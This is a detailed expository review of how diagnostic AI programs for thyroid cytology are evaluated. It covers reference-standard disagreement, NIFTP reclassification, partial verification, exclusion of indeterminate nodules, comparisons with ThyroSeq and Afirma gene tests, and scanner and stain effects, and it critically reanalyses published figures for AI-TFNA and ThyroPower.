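Pathologists agree more often about removed tissue, though not always. In the Cibas study, local and expert pathologists agreed on whether a nodule was benign or malignant for 91% of 776 nodules. They disagreed most about follicular and Hürthle-cell carcinomas, where the diagnosis depends on finding invasion. In *Histopathologic Assessment of Capsular Invasion in Follicular Thyroid Neoplasms* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020), 11 thyroid pathologists reviewed 20 tumours in which invasion of the capsule was in doubt. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.545 for whether the tumour was malignant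 and 0.186 for the category "questionable invasion".

In *Diagnostic challenges in the assessment of thyroid neoplasms using nuclear features*, Harahap, Mutmainnah and colleagues report similar results for 15 Indonesian pathologists and 14 tumours, with a kappa of 0.27 for capsular invasion and 0.35 for vascular invasion. Both samples were small, and Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, so these values are lower than one would expect in everyday work. But a better test for category IV would have to sort tumours like these.

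### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Errors in the reference standard limit how accurate a program can appear. If two pathologists have the same accuracy, a, and make their mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. An agreement rate of 91% then means that a² + (1 − a)² = 0.91, which gives a ≈ 0.95. A program that was always right would therefore score about 95% against either of them, and a program as accurate as they are would score 91%. If pathologists tend to make the same mistakes on difficult tumours, as seems likely, a is lower, and so is the score of a program that is always right.

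For the six Bethesda categories, the experts' rereadings give a rough limit on how often a program can match a cytologist's category. This limit is higher than the rate at which cytologists match themselves. If a cytologist would call a slide category III on 70% of readings and category II on 30%, two readings match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, but a program that always answers "III" matches a single reading 70% of the time. In general, if two readings match with probability s, no program can match one reading more often than √s, because the square of the largest probability cannot exceed the sum of all the squares. For experts who repeat themselves 60% to 83% of the time, the limit is between 77% and 91%.

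Some published accuracies are higher than this, possibly because the test set contains mostly easy slides or because the reference is the consensus of several readers, which is more consistent than one reader's opinion. A more worrying possibility is that the same cytologists labelled both the training and the test slides, and the program learned their habits, including their mistakes.

### NIFTP, a tumour no longer called cancer

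Non-invasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features (NIFTP) is a tumour with a clear border that grows in follicles and has nuclei resembling those of papillary carcinoma, but does not invade its capsule or blood vessels. *Non‐Invasive Follicular Thyroid Neoplasm With Papillary‐Like Nuclear Features (NIFTPs)* (Wu and Hou, 2025) describes how a group of 24 pathologists gave it this name in 2016, when it was called a variant of papillary carcinoma. The group had followed 109 patients for 10 to 26 years after removal of half the gland and no radioactive iodine, and all were alive and free of disease. Of 101 patients with the invasive form of the tumour, 12 had an adverse event such as a recurrence.

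The new name changes a program's measured accuracy even when the program is unchanged. An invented test set has 100 benign nodules and 100 tumours classed as cancers under the old rule, including ten NIFTPs. A program flags 85 of the 90 other cancers, eight of the NIFTPs and ten of the benign nodules. Under the old rule its sensitivity is 93% and its specificity 90%. Under the new rule the ten NIFTPs count with the benign nodules, so sensitivity is 85 of 90, or 94%, and specificity is 92 of 110, or 84%.

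Researchers still classify NIFTP in both ways. Słowińska-Klencka and colleagues counted it as malignant because surgeons should remove it. *Performance of Seven-Gene Panel Testing for Risk Stratification of Thyroid Nodules* counts it as benign because it is indolent. Either choice is defensible, depending on whether the test is meant to find nodules that need an operation or nodules that are cancer. Old archived tissue is a separate problem. Słowińska-Klencka and colleagues used nodules from 2010 to 2018 and did not re-examine the earlier ones for NIFTP.

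The effect varies by region. Wu and Hou cite a pooled analysis in which NIFTP made up 9.3% of papillary cancers in North America, 9.6% in Europe and 2.1% in Asia. *Preoperative assessment of NIFTP clinicopathological characteristics and its impact on avoiding overtreatment* attributes the gap more to differences in how pathologists work than to ethnicity. If so, some nodules labelled as cancer in Asian test sets would be diagnosed as NIFTP in Europe, and the low Asian figure offers little reassurance about programs developed in China or Vietnam.

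NIFTP matters most for indeterminate nodules, since cytologists place 75–80% of aspirated NIFTPs in the indeterminate categories. In *NIFTP-adjusted risk estimation of Bethesda thyroid cytology categories*, Leoncini, Camponovo and colleagues (2024) cite the third edition of the Bethesda system, where treating NIFTP as benign lowers the average risk of malignancy by 6.4 percentage points in category III, 7.1 in IV and 9.1 in V. They suspect that these adjustments are too large because the figures come from surgical series. Of the 19 NIFTPs in their own series, only nine were aspirated before surgery, and only 53–58% met the usual ultrasound criteria for aspiration.

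### Partial verification

Surgeons do not choose patients at random. In *Performance of ACR TI-RADS and the Bethesda System*, a study at a children's hospital, histology was available for only 35.6% of aspirates. When only some patients, chosen for a reason, receive the reference standard, this is called partial verification, and it can badly distort sensitivity and specificity.

A program reads the slides of 1,000 nodules, 100 of which are cancers. Its true sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Surgeons operate on 80% of the nodules it calls positive and 10% of those it calls negative.

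| | Cancer | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program positive, all nodules | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Program negative, all nodules | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Program positive, operated | 72 | 72 | 144 |
| Program negative, operated | 1 | 81 | 82 |

A researcher who has only the histology sees only the last two rows. Sensitivity appears to be 72 of 73, or 99%, because nine of the ten cancers the program missed were not removed. Specificity appears to be 81 of 153, or 53%, because most of the benign nodules it correctly cleared were not operated on.

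The Begg–Greenes correction recovers the true sensitivity and specificity by using the predictive values among operated nodules, which are still right. Half of the operated positives are cancers (72 of 144), as are half of all positives (90 of 180). Among negatives, the share is 1 in 82 both for operated nodules and overall. The program has a result for every slide, so the total numbers of positives and negatives are known. Applying the shares to these totals gives 180 × 1/2 = 90 detected cancers and 820 × 1/82 = 10 missed ones, so sensitivity is 90/100. The remaining 90 positives and 810 negatives are benign, so specificity is 810/900.

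In general, let T+ and T− be a positive and a negative result and D the presence of cancer. Bayes' theorem then gives:

Sensitivity = P(T+)·P(D|T+) / [P(T+)·P(D|T+) + P(T−)·P(D|T−)]

Specificity = P(T−)·[1 − P(D|T−)] / {P(T−)·[1 − P(D|T−)] + P(T+)·[1 − P(D|T+)]}

P(T+) and P(T−) come from all patients, while the probabilities of cancer after a positive and a negative program result come only from those who had surgery. The calculation assumes that, among nodules with the same program result, the decision to operate is unrelated to whether the nodule is cancer.

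That assumption rarely holds exactly, because surgeons also consider the ultrasound, growth and symptoms. Suppose they therefore operated on five of the ten missed cancers and 77 of the 810 correctly cleared nodules. The number of operations is the same, but 5 of the 82 operated negatives are now cancers. The correction would estimate 50 missed cancers and a sensitivity of 64%, although the true sensitivity is still 90%. The estimate also depends on very few cases. With no cancers among the 82 operated negatives it would be 100%, and with two it would be 82%.

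Researchers can improve on this by recording what influenced the surgeons' decisions. In most studies of thyroid software, the surgeons never saw the program's output and acted largely on the cytologist's category. The sensible approach is therefore to group nodules by both category and program result, correct for missing surgical diagnoses within each group, and add up the estimates. This is hardest for category II, because few of its patients have surgery and those who do usually have some other reason for concern. In the Cibas study, where every nodule had histology, about 10% of those with benign cytology were cancers, compared with the 4% average that the Bethesda system now gives for category II. Li and Wang accept this kind of weighting only when its assumptions are credible, and note that it cannot supply the missing diagnoses.

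### AI-TFNA's 96.50%

AI-TFNA's developers compared their program with histology on 1,884 slides in categories II, V and VI, from patients who had surgery at the three hospitals that also supplied the training slides. The program agreed with the surgical diagnosis on 96.50% of the slides (95% interval 95.67% to 97.33%). Su and colleagues point out that this result covers only three categories and warn against extending such results to the full range of aspirates.

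It is unclear how many of the 1,884 nodules in *Cytological Classification Diagnosis for Thyroid Nodules via Multimodal Model Deep Learning* were benign, because the main text gives no count of benign and malignant cases. The results section presents the nodules as a mixture of categories with "corresponding histological diagnosis results", but according to the methods section, the same patients' "surgical specimens were confirmed as thyroid malignancies by histopathology".

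Taken literally, the methods section means that all 1,884 patients had cancer. The 96.50% would then be a sensitivity, and a program that called every slide malignant would have scored 100%. The developers' account of the errors fits this reading. They attribute missed diagnoses to blurred cells and slides with too few atypical cells, and they mention no benign nodule that the program called malignant. But every category II slide in the set would then be a cancer that cytologists had read as benign. A program that caught most of those would have clearly outperformed the cytologists, and the developers would be very unlikely to leave that out. It therefore seems somewhat more likely that the set included both benign and malignant nodules and that the methods section is loosely worded.

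If it was a mixture, the proportion of cancers matters a great deal, because accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by the numbers of malignant and benign cases. Surgeons operate on most patients in categories V and VI and few in II, so most cases were probably cancers. If 90% were, an accuracy of 96.5% could come from a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 83%, or from a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 65%.

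The Begg–Greenes correction would need the number of positive and negative program results among all patients in these categories, operated or not, and the histology of the operated ones split by program result. The main text has neither. If the literal reading is right, more data on unoperated patients would not help, because the cases would have entered the set because they were cancers, which the correction's assumption rules out. Every operated nodule would be a cancer whatever the program's result, so the formula would count every nodule at the three hospitals as a cancer, and specificity would be zero divided by zero.

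The figure is also slightly above the 95% that a perfect program might score against a single pathologist. This is possible because the comparison left out the indeterminate categories, which contain many of the follicular tumours that pathologists disagree about. The developers did examine 120 operated nodules from categories III and IV separately. Histology showed that 34 were benign, and the program called four of those benign, a specificity of 12% (95% interval about 5% to 27%). This is the only result in the main text from nodules that histology had explicitly shown to be benign.

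### The case for cytology labels

Given these problems, researchers might consider using the Bethesda category instead of histology as the reference standard. Every patient with an aspirate gets a category, so a study can include large numbers of consecutive patients, not only those selected for surgery. Doctors use the category to decide what to do next, and a program that assists cytologists is meant to help them assign it. Histological diagnosis also takes account of invasion, which aspirated cells cannot show.

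In *Clinical validation of an artificial intelligence model for thyroid fine-needle aspiration biopsy*, Goens, Apey and colleagues (2026) tested a program that reads ultrasound images and recommends which nodules to aspirate. They used 101 nodules at a Chilean public hospital, with the cytologist's category as the reference standard, and counted category III or above as positive. They defend this choice carefully, presenting the sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 41% as measures of how well the program finds nodules that need further investigation, which is a narrower claim than detecting cancer.

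In their follow-up data, one of the 66 patients in category II turned out to have cancer. The program had recommended an aspirate for that nodule, but this was scored as a false positive because the key was based on cytology. Four nodules were scored as misses, three of them in category IV. None of those three went to surgery, and at least two had a low-risk molecular result and stayed stable on ultrasound, so the program was probably right about them.

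The main objection to cytology labels is that a program is marked wrong whenever it is right and the cytologist is wrong. A study that uses these labels can therefore show that a program matches cytologists, but not that it improves on them. Matching cytologists may be enough for a program that only sorts obvious slides to save time. Developers who claim that their program will prevent unnecessary operations or catch missed cancers need histology or long follow-up, with the unoperated patients accounted for.

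Li and Wang suggest a composite standard, fixed in advance, that adds long follow-up for patients without surgery and leaves the final diagnosis to assessors who do not know the program's answer. Such a standard can inflate accuracy if it includes a test that the program also uses as an input. They describe a study of 333 patients with indeterminate nodules in which a program combined ultrasound images with the result of a molecular test. Its AUROC was 0.831, against 0.728 for the Bethesda category and molecular test without the images. But the researchers had labelled some unoperated nodules benign partly because of the molecular test, so both AUROCs may be too high.

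## Indeterminate nodules and the cases that test sets leave out

Even with a perfect reference standard, a study can overstate a program's accuracy by leaving out the difficult patients. The case mix of a test set, which statisticians also call its spectrum, is the share of each kind of case in it, such as clearly benign smears, typical papillary carcinomas and slides with too few cells. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on these kinds of case, weighted by their shares:

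accuracy = w₁·a₁ + w₂·a₂ + … + w_K·a_K

Here w₁ is the share of cases of the first kind, and a₁ is the program's accuracy on them. Removing a kind of case on which the program does badly raises its overall accuracy, even though the program hasn't changed.

### How exclusions raise accuracy

Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 aspirates: 600 in category II, 100 in V or VI, 200 in III or IV, and 100 that are inadequate. A program correctly classifies 96% of the nodules in II, V and VI and 60% of those in III and IV, and gives no useful result for inadequate slides. Its accuracy is 96% (672 of 700) when tested on II, V and VI alone. Adding the indeterminate slides lowers this to 88% (792 of 900), and including all the aspirates, with the inadequate ones counted as failures, lowers it to 79% (792 of 1,000).

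The two AUROCs that Wang and colleagues report for ThyroPower at its development hospital show a similar effect. Leaving out categories III and IV cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 7% to 1%. Including less common lesions in the test also lowered the AUROC of a program that Su and colleagues describe, from 0.986 to 0.946. That program reads frozen sections, the slices of tissue that pathologists freeze and examine during an operation.

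Many thyroid studies have not included such cases. VandeHaar, Al-Asi and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Cytopathology Artificial Intelligence*, found that most programs only had to distinguish two kinds of lesion, using limited data. Testing a program only on benign nodules and papillary carcinoma does not show how well it identifies rarer cancers. Hirokawa, Niioka and colleagues (2023), in *Application of deep learning as an ancillary diagnostic tool*, included rarer cancers in their 148,395 microscope images from 393 nodules. Their network did well on most tumour types, but its sensitivity for poorly differentiated carcinoma, a rare and aggressive cancer, was only 35.4%.

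AI-TFNA's accuracy of 96.50% also excludes the indeterminate categories. On a separate set of 149 slides from Nanfang Hospital, which five cytologists also read, the program's accuracy was 75.17%. The gap may reflect a harder task as well as a different case mix, since the readers had to assign Bethesda categories rather than only separate benign from malignant.

The external test has a less visible exclusion, almost certainly of the indeterminate nodules. The abstract of *Cytological Classification Diagnosis for Thyroid Nodules via Multimodal Model Deep Learning* gives an external cohort of 2,153 samples, but the external sensitivities and specificities come from 2,016 slides. The difference of 137 matches the 105 category III and 32 category IV slides that Huayin Health Medical Group, one of the four external centres, supplied to a separate analysis. The other three external centres do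 not appear in that analysis, so they seem to have contributed no category III or IV slides, although these categories are common.

If AI-TFNA's adequacy rule misses an inadequate slide, the slide still gets a diagnosis, and a patient whose slide is called benign may not get a repeat aspirate. The developers tested the rule on 1,500 slides, 405 of them inadequate. It classified 93.27% of the slides correctly, but the share of inadequate slides it caught was 98.52% at Peking University Shenzhen Hospital, 91.11% at Nanfang and 73.33% at Zhengzhou. Testing the diagnosis step only on adequate slides leaves out the effect of these misses.

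### Why aspirated cells cannot show invasion

A follicular carcinoma differs from an adenoma in that it invades blood vessels or the capsule, a thin shell of fibrous tissue around the tumour. To look for invasion, a pathologist examines slices from the edge of the removed nodule, where it may be small and in only one place. Fine-needle aspiration draws out loose cells without preserving their positions in the nodule, and a cell from the site of invasion can look the same on the slide as one from the centre.

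In *The role of artificial intelligence in thyroid cytology of indeterminate nodules*, Tralongo, Ballato and colleagues (2026) call this a biological limitation rather than a problem of interpretation. A better reader can't recover information that the sample doesn't contain. If carcinomas had slightly larger nuclei on average, for example, a program could rank them above adenomas more often than chance would. But it would still make errors where the two groups overlap, however many slides it trained on.

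Some studies have nevertheless reported separating follicular adenomas from follicular carcinomas with high accuracy. Hirokawa's network recognised 86.7% of the adenomas and 93.9% of the carcinomas, but the study had nearly 380 images per nodule, so leakage between the training and test sets could produce figures like these. VandeHaar and colleagues describe a 2018 network that separated the two tumours with 100% accuracy, but on only nine cases. The 95% confidence interval for nine out of nine is 70% to 100%, and the researchers had selected the images.

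Category III is more mixed, and a program has more information to use in its slides. Tralongo and colleagues list inflammation, cyst degeneration, scanty cells and a poor view of the nucleus among the reasons for an indeterminate report. Some category III slides contain a papillary carcinoma whose abnormal nuclei are few or partly hidden, and a program that examines every cell might find them. Others come from benign nodules with reactive changes that resemble cancer. Judging whether a program can tell these two kinds of slide apart requires both its sensitivity and its specificity.

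### What the programs achieved in categories III and IV

Hirokawa and colleagues tested their network on 35 category III nodules and reported a sensitivity of 94.7%, a specificity of 14.4%, a positive predictive value of 56.3% and a negative predictive value of 66.7%. For 35 nodules, only one set of counts fits the sensitivity and the two predictive values: 18 cancers detected, one missed, 14 benign nodules flagged and two cleared. These counts give a specificity of 2 in 16, or 12.5%, so the published 14.4% is probably an error.

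The high sensitivity is of little use because the specificity is so low. The network cleared only three nodules, and one of them was a cancer. Its positive predictive value was 56%, compared with 54% if it had flagged all 35 nodules. The likelihood ratio of a positive result, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), was 0.947/0.875 = 1.08, so a positive result multiplies the odds of cancer by 1.08. For a patient with the average category III risk of 22%, it would raise the risk to about 23%. Su and colleagues use the study as their example of why high sensitivity alone does not resolve diagnostic uncertainty.

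ThyroPower's developers instead collected 186 category III samples with known status for BRAF V600E, a mutation typical of papillary carcinoma. The program classified 39 of the 43 samples with the mutation (91%) as malignant. Steward, Carty and colleagues (2018), in *Performance of a Multigene Genomic Classifier in Thyroid Nodules With Indeterminate Cytology*, found cancer in all nine of their nodules with this mutation, so it is reasonable to treat the 43 as cancers and the 91% as a sensitivity, with a 95% interval of about 78% to 96%.

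The abstract doesn't report how many of the other 143 samples the program called malignant, or how many were cancers. If the program flagged 20 of them, it had found a real difference between the two groups. If it flagged 130, it was calling nine in ten category III slides malignant whatever they contained, and the result of 39 out of 43 would be the same. Some of the 143 were probably cancers as well, because many thyroid cancers lack the mutation. In the Steward study, only nine of the 76 nodules with cancer or NIFTP had it.

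Cancers with the mutation are also the easiest to recognise under a microscope, since it occurs mainly in classical papillary carcinoma, which has distinctive nuclei. A laboratory that can test for BRAF V600E will find these cancers without the program. For laboratories that can't, the 91% is encouraging, but they would need the false-positive rate before acting on it. VandeHaar and colleagues, who searched the literature up to February 2024, found no studies testing a program against molecular results in category III. ThyroPower came later, but the BRAF comparison covers only one mutation.

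AI-TFNA has the largest set of indeterminate slides, 719 from four centres. The program cannot answer III or IV, so it must put each of these slides into I, II, V or VI. Adding up the rows for the four centres gives these totals:

| Cytologist's category | Slides | Program: I | Program: II | Program: V | Program: VI | V or VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| III | 427 | 16 | 78 | 262 | 71 | 333 (77.99%) |
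| IV | 292 | 0 | 27 | 110 | 155 | 265 (90.75%) |
| Both | 719 | 16 | 105 | 372 | 226 | 598 (83.17%) |

The published totals row has 104, 347 and 220 slides in II, V and VI, which do not match the table's other rows or add up to 719. The percentages in the last column are correct, but the developers wrongly call them "sensitivity", since most of these 719 patients have no histology to show who had cancer. The developers treated every category III or IV slide as a positive case, so a program that called all of them malignant would score 100%.

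At the Bethesda system's average risks of malignancy, 22% for category III and 30% for category IV, the 719 nodules would include about 94 cancers in category III and 88 in category IV. Even if the program had flagged every one, 239 of its 333 flags in category III and 177 of its 265 in category IV would be false positives, about 70% overall. The true risk at these hospitals may well be higher, but it would have to be far higher to justify the program's putting 155 of the 292 category IV slides into category VI, where the average risk is 97%.

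Of the 34 operated nodules in these categories that proved benign, the program called four benign (12%). It called 105 of all 719 indeterminate slides benign (15%), so the nodules that proved benign were no more likely to get a benign result than indeterminate nodules overall. The developers present the four as operations that the program could have prevented, but that holds only if it did not also call some of the other 86 operated nodules benign, and they do not report how many of those it called benign.

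The most promising result comes from Dov's group. According to Tralongo and colleagues, its 2023 program automatically classified only 45.1% of slides as benign or malignant. Cancer was present in 2.7% of the cases classified as benign and 94.7% of those classified as malignant. The program also moved 21.3% of indeterminate cases into the benign group, where the risk of cancer was 1.8%, below the average for category II. The reliability of that figure depends on the number of nodules. If it was one cancer among 55, the upper end of the 95% interval would be about 10%.

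Specificity in indeterminate nodules ranges from 14.4% to 100% across studies, according to a 2025 review that Tralongo and colleagues cite. This wide range suggests that the studies tested different patients and counted results differently.

### How the gene tests for the same nodules did it

Commercial laboratories already sell genetic tests of the aspirated cells, meant to spare patients with indeterminate nodules an operation. The validation of these tests is a fair standard for slide-reading programs, because the patients and the clinical decision are the same.

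ThyroSeq v3 sequences parts of 112 genes linked to thyroid cancer. It scores each genetic change it finds 0, 1 or 2, according to how strongly the change is associated with cancer, and a total of 2 or more is positive. Steward and colleagues recruited 782 patients with 1,013 nodules at nine American centres and one in Singapore in 2015 and 2016. At each aspiration, staff saved some material in a preservative tube and froze it. The team kept the 286 samples from category III, IV and V nodules that surgeons later removed, and sent them to a laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh.

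The people who ran the test did not know the cytology or the histology, and the cytologists and pathologists did not know the test result. A panel of expert thyroid pathologists reviewed 274 of the 286 nodules. The results for the two indeterminate categories appear below, alongside those of the slide-reading programs and of Afirma GSC, the other widely used test.

| Test | Operated nodules | Category | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
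|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThyroSeq v3 | 154 | III | 91% (77–97%) | 85% (77–90%) |
| ThyroSeq v3 | 93 | IV | 97% (85–100%) | 75% (63–84%) |
| Afirma GSC | 190 | III and IV | 91% (79–98%) | 68% (60–76%) |
| Network of Hirokawa and colleagues | 35 | III | 94.7% | 12.5% (from the counts) |
| AI-TFNA | 120 | III and IV | not reported | 12% (5–27%) |

Sensitivity is about the same across the tests for which it is reported, but specificity varies. In categories III and IV, ThyroSeq returned a negative result for 61% of nodules, and 3% of these nodules were cancers or NIFTPs, which the team counted as positive. The four tumours it missed were all at an early stage.

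Afirma GSC uses RNA to measure the activity of more than 10,000 genes. Clinical Thyroidology for the Public, a digest from the American Thyroid Association, describes its validation on stored material from 210 nodules in 199 patients at 49 American institutions. All the patients had surgery, and nobody treating them knew the genetic result. *Molecular diagnostics in the evaluation of thyroid nodules* reports a final sample of 190, with a cancer rate of 24%, a positive predictive value of 47% and a negative predictive value of 96%.

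Afirma GSC was tested blind on samples left over from the validation of an earlier version, so the study was not a prospective validation as defined here. The ThyroSeq study may not meet that definition either, because the laboratory could run the frozen samples after recruitment had ended, and version 3 may have been unfinished when the first patients enrolled. Some of Steward's co-authors work at the university whose laboratory ran the test. The centres were experienced, and the researchers warn that results could differ elsewhere.

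Genetic tests fail on some samples, just as some slides are inadequate. Of the 286 ThyroSeq samples, 29 (10%) had too little genetic material or too few thyroid cells, and the published accuracy excludes them. Counting the failures in categories III and IV lowers the share of nodules with a negative result from 61% to 55%.

The cancer rate ranged from 9% to 60% across ThyroSeq's ten study centres. If sensitivity and specificity were the same at all of them, a negative result would be right 99% of the time at the centre with the lowest rate and 90% of the time at the centre with the highest. A positive result would be right 34% and 88% of the time, respectively. A doctor therefore needs to know the local cancer rate to use either predictive value.

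Gene tests also have trouble identifying invasion, because the mutations often arise before it. Of the 60 test-positive nodules with changes in RAS genes or other changes with a similar effect, 37 were cancer or NIFTP on histology and 23 were benign. ThyroSeq was negative for 37 of 47 follicular adenomas and detected three of four follicular carcinomas. Four carcinomas are too few to give a useful estimate of sensitivity for the cancer that makes category IV so difficult.

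Researchers could use this design to test a slide-reading program at fairly low cost, because glass slides keep for years. They could scan the slides of every category III and IV nodule that went to surgery at several hospitals, run a finished program on them, and have pathologists who had not seen its output settle the diagnoses.

### What happened in routine use

Once a hospital starts using a gene test, the results influence who has surgery, so only some nodules have their diagnosis confirmed, and which ones depends partly on the test (partial verification). *Comparing the diagnostic accuracy of Afirma GSC to ThyroSeq V3* (Dowell, Begum and colleagues, 2025) pooled 26 studies, nearly all American. Among nodules that surgeons removed, sensitivity was 94% for Afirma GSC and 96% for ThyroSeq v3, much as in the original studies, but specificity was only 42% and 40%. When the reviewers assumed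 that every unoperated nodule with a negative result was benign, specificity rose to 86% and 83%.

In *Ultrasound Features and Performance of Afirma Gene Sequencing Classifier*, the test's specificity depends on whether the calculation includes nodules that were not removed. The test gave 195 nodules a benign result and 42 a suspicious one. Surgeons removed all 42 suspicious nodules, and 22 were benign. They removed only 24 of the 195 with a benign result, because those had grown, and 21 of the 24 were benign. Among the operated nodules, specificity is 21 of 43, or 49%. If the 171 nodules left in place were all benign, it is 192 of 214, or 90%.

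The higher figure is probably close to the true specificity, because even a fair number of hidden cancers among the 171 nodules would hardly change it. Sensitivity is far less certain. If there were no hidden cancers, it is 20 of 23, or 87%. Three of the 24 removed nodules were cancers, and if the same proportion of the 171 were too, about 21 in all, sensitivity would be 20 of 44, or 45%. The real proportion among the 171 is likely to be much lower, because surgeons had picked the nodules that were growing. Only long follow-up can establish that proportion, and Dowell and colleagues note that the length of follow-up varied between studies.

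Routine data are also limited for some groups of patients. *The Diagnostic Performance of Afirma Genomic Sequencing Classifier* covers 184 nodules in 160 Black and Hispanic patients, but only 47 of the patients had surgery, so the rest have no histology. Dowell and colleagues found only one randomised trial among their 26 studies and rated five studies as good, 17 as fair and four as poor. The evidence for gene tests is better than for slide-reading programs, but it does not establish how many cancers gene tests miss.

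### Adding ultrasound to the slide

If cells alone cannot settle an indeterminate nodule, a program might do better by also using ultrasound images, which show the nodule's edge and shape. Doctors already combine the two. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Combined Fine-Needle Aspiration Biopsy and Ultrasonography for Malignancy* reported an AUROC in categories III and IV of 0.60 for cytology, 0.61 for ultrasound and 0.78 for a model that used both. If the researchers tested the model on the same patients they fitted it to, part of the gain is due to overfitting.

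Sun Yat-sen Memorial Hospital, where ThyroPower's developers work, has registered a study of this idea for category III nodules as NCT07488325. The researchers plan to build one model for ultrasound images, one for whole-slide images of the aspirate and one that combines them. DecenTrialz (2026), which republishes the registry entry, gives a target of 396 patients and lists Jingliang Ruan, one of ThyroPower's authors, as a contact. The study was due to run from 1 March to 15 July 2026, according to AI Analytics (2026). No results appear to have come out by early December 2026.

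The TrialX version of the registry entry for *Multimodal Assessment of Malignancy in Atypia of Undetermined Significance in Thyroid Nodules* (2026) is inconsistent about the study's design. The overview describes the study as prospective, but the detailed description is of a retrospective study at a single centre, with consecutive patients from January 2016 to December 2024. The detailed description is more likely to be right, because few teams could recruit, in four months, 396 category III patients who had surgery. If so, the study will be an internal validation at best.

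The study admits only patients who had surgery, so it will miss the category III nodules that doctors judged safe to watch. Its reference standard is histology "or BRAFV600E mutation", which conflicts with that rule, since every operated patient has histology anyway. If the team accepts the mutation in place of surgery, it will add unoperated cancers to the test set but no unoperated benign nodules, and the added cancers will mostly be classical papillary carcinomas, the easiest kind to recognise. Most of the enrolment period overlaps with that of ThyroPower's training patients, so if the new slide model builds on ThyroPower, the team will have to keep those patients out of the test.

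## How slide preparation, staining and scanners change the results

A program that works at one hospital can do worse at another because the patients differ, the cytologists label the same cells differently, or the laboratory produces different-looking images of the same cells. Negrelli and colleagues use the term "domain shift" for differences in stain, scanner, preparation and patients. The term is of little help to a hospital because it combines differences the hospital can change, such as scanner settings, with ones it can't, such as its patients.

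Let c stand for the cells that a needle draws from a nodule, x for the image of them and y for the label that the study counts as right. At any one hospital, the probability of meeting image x with label y is

P(x, y) = Σ P(c) · P(x | c) · P(y | c)

where the sum runs over everything the needle might draw. P(c) describes the patients, P(x | c) the laboratory and its scanner, and P(y | c) the labelling. Each kind of shift changes one of these factors. A test at a new hospital measures the effect of all three together, so a lower score there does not show which one changed.

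Cervical screening provides an example of a shift in patients. Nitta, Sugiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical-grade autonomous cytopathology through whole-slide edge tomography*, tested a program at four Japanese centres. One was a community screening centre with younger women, whose slides contain more navicular cells, which are harmless and full of glycogen but resemble mildly abnormal cells. False alarms fell once the team taught the program to recognise navicular cells as a separate type. A better stain or scanner would not have reduced them. The Polish readers described earlier illustrate a shift in labelling, since they used category V at very different rates on the same glass slides.

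Images can differ even within one laboratory. Negrelli and colleagues list fixation time, dye concentration, acidity, rinsing and new batches of reagent as causes of colour changes, and add that scanner type, file compression and magnification can also affect a program. Preparation changes more than colour. Liquid-based processing, for example, scatters some follicular groups before they reach the slide.

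### The same slides through a scanner and a phone

*Thyroid Cytopathology Cancer Diagnosis from Smartphone Images Using Machine Learning* (Assaad, Dov and colleagues, 2023) isolates the effect of image capture. The team trained a network on 964 scanned slides and tested it on 100 slides, capturing matching regions of each with both a scanner and a phone camera. Li and Wang report AUROCs of 0.978 (95% interval 0.954–1.000) for the scanner and 0.895 (0.823–0.966) for the phone. The patients, cells, stain and diagnoses were identical, so the difference must come from how the images were captured. When comparing one malignant slide with one benign slide, the network rated the benign slide as more likely to be malignant in 2.2% of pairs with the scanner and 10.5% with the phone.

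Assaad and colleagues then retrained the network with colour augmentation, which randomly alters the colours of training images so that the network doesn't rely on particular shades. The AUROC on phone images rose to 0.960 (0.918–1.000), recovering nearly four-fifths of the loss. Colour therefore seems to explain most of the loss, and sharpness, lighting or chance may explain the rest. Scanners in two hospitals probably differ less than a scanner and a phone do, so this was a severe test of a change in imaging device. It did not test changes in slide preparation, which camera settings cannot correct.

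### AI-TFNA at seven centres

*Cytological Classification Diagnosis for Thyroid Nodules via Multimodal Model Deep Learning* describes AI-TFNA, a program trained on 4,421 slides from three Chinese hospitals and tested internally on another 13,939. Four other centres supplied 2,153 samples between August 2024 and August 2025. All the slides were liquid-based, so the study doesn't show how the program performs on conventional smears.

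Each training hospital prepared its slides in its own way. The developers scanned them on a Shengqiang scanner at 20× and 40×, and on a Hamamatsu NanoZoomer and a Leica Aperio at 40×. The last column below shows how many inadequate slides the program's adequacy rule caught. These counts are calculated from the developers' percentages, which match exactly if each hospital had 135 inadequate slides.

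| Training hospital | Preparation | Stain | Inadequate slides caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanfang, Guangzhou | SurePath | Papanicolaou | 123 of 135 (91.1%) |
| Peking University Shenzhen | SurePath | Haematoxylin and eosin | 133 of 135 (98.5%) |
| First Affiliated, Zhengzhou | ThinPrep | Papanicolaou | 99 of 135 (73.3%) |

The developers attribute the low figure at Zhengzhou to ThinPrep. Clumps of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, stick to the ThinPrep filter and end up on the slide, where the program misclassifies them as benign follicular cells. This can change whether a slide passes as adequate. The program counts ten cells for each large follicular cluster and five for each small one, and classes the slide as inadequate if the total is below 60, following the Bethesda requirement of six groups of ten. Six large clumps of lymphocytes are enough for an otherwise empty slide to pass.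 The developers describe the result as extra false positives for category I (inadequate), but the error produces false negatives, because inadequate slides are classed as adequate.

This mechanism is plausible, but the study design cannot confirm it because Zhengzhou was the only hospital using ThinPrep. Hashimoto thyroiditis fills the gland with lymphocytes, so a hospital with many such patients would have more clumps with any preparation. Checking for clumps on the 36 slides that the rule missed at Zhengzhou would be a first step, but showing that ThinPrep was responsible would require comparing two preparations from the same patients.

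On 7,351 slides in categories II, V and VI from the three training hospitals, the program correctly identified 85.37% of category V slides and 83.78% of category VI slides. The developers also report a "specificity of TBS II" of 97.13%, which makes sense as the share of V and VI slides that the program did not call benign. Its confidence interval fits about 4,300 slides, close to the 4,200 or so that the intervals for V and VI imply. The figure can't be the share of benign slides that the program called benign, because the program put 363 category II slides in category V at Nanfang alone. For those errors to be only 2.87% of benign slides, there would have to be more than 12,600 benign slides, which is more than the whole set. Subtracting the 4,200 V and VI slides from the total leaves roughly 3,150 benign slides, and the program put at least 11.5% of them in category V.

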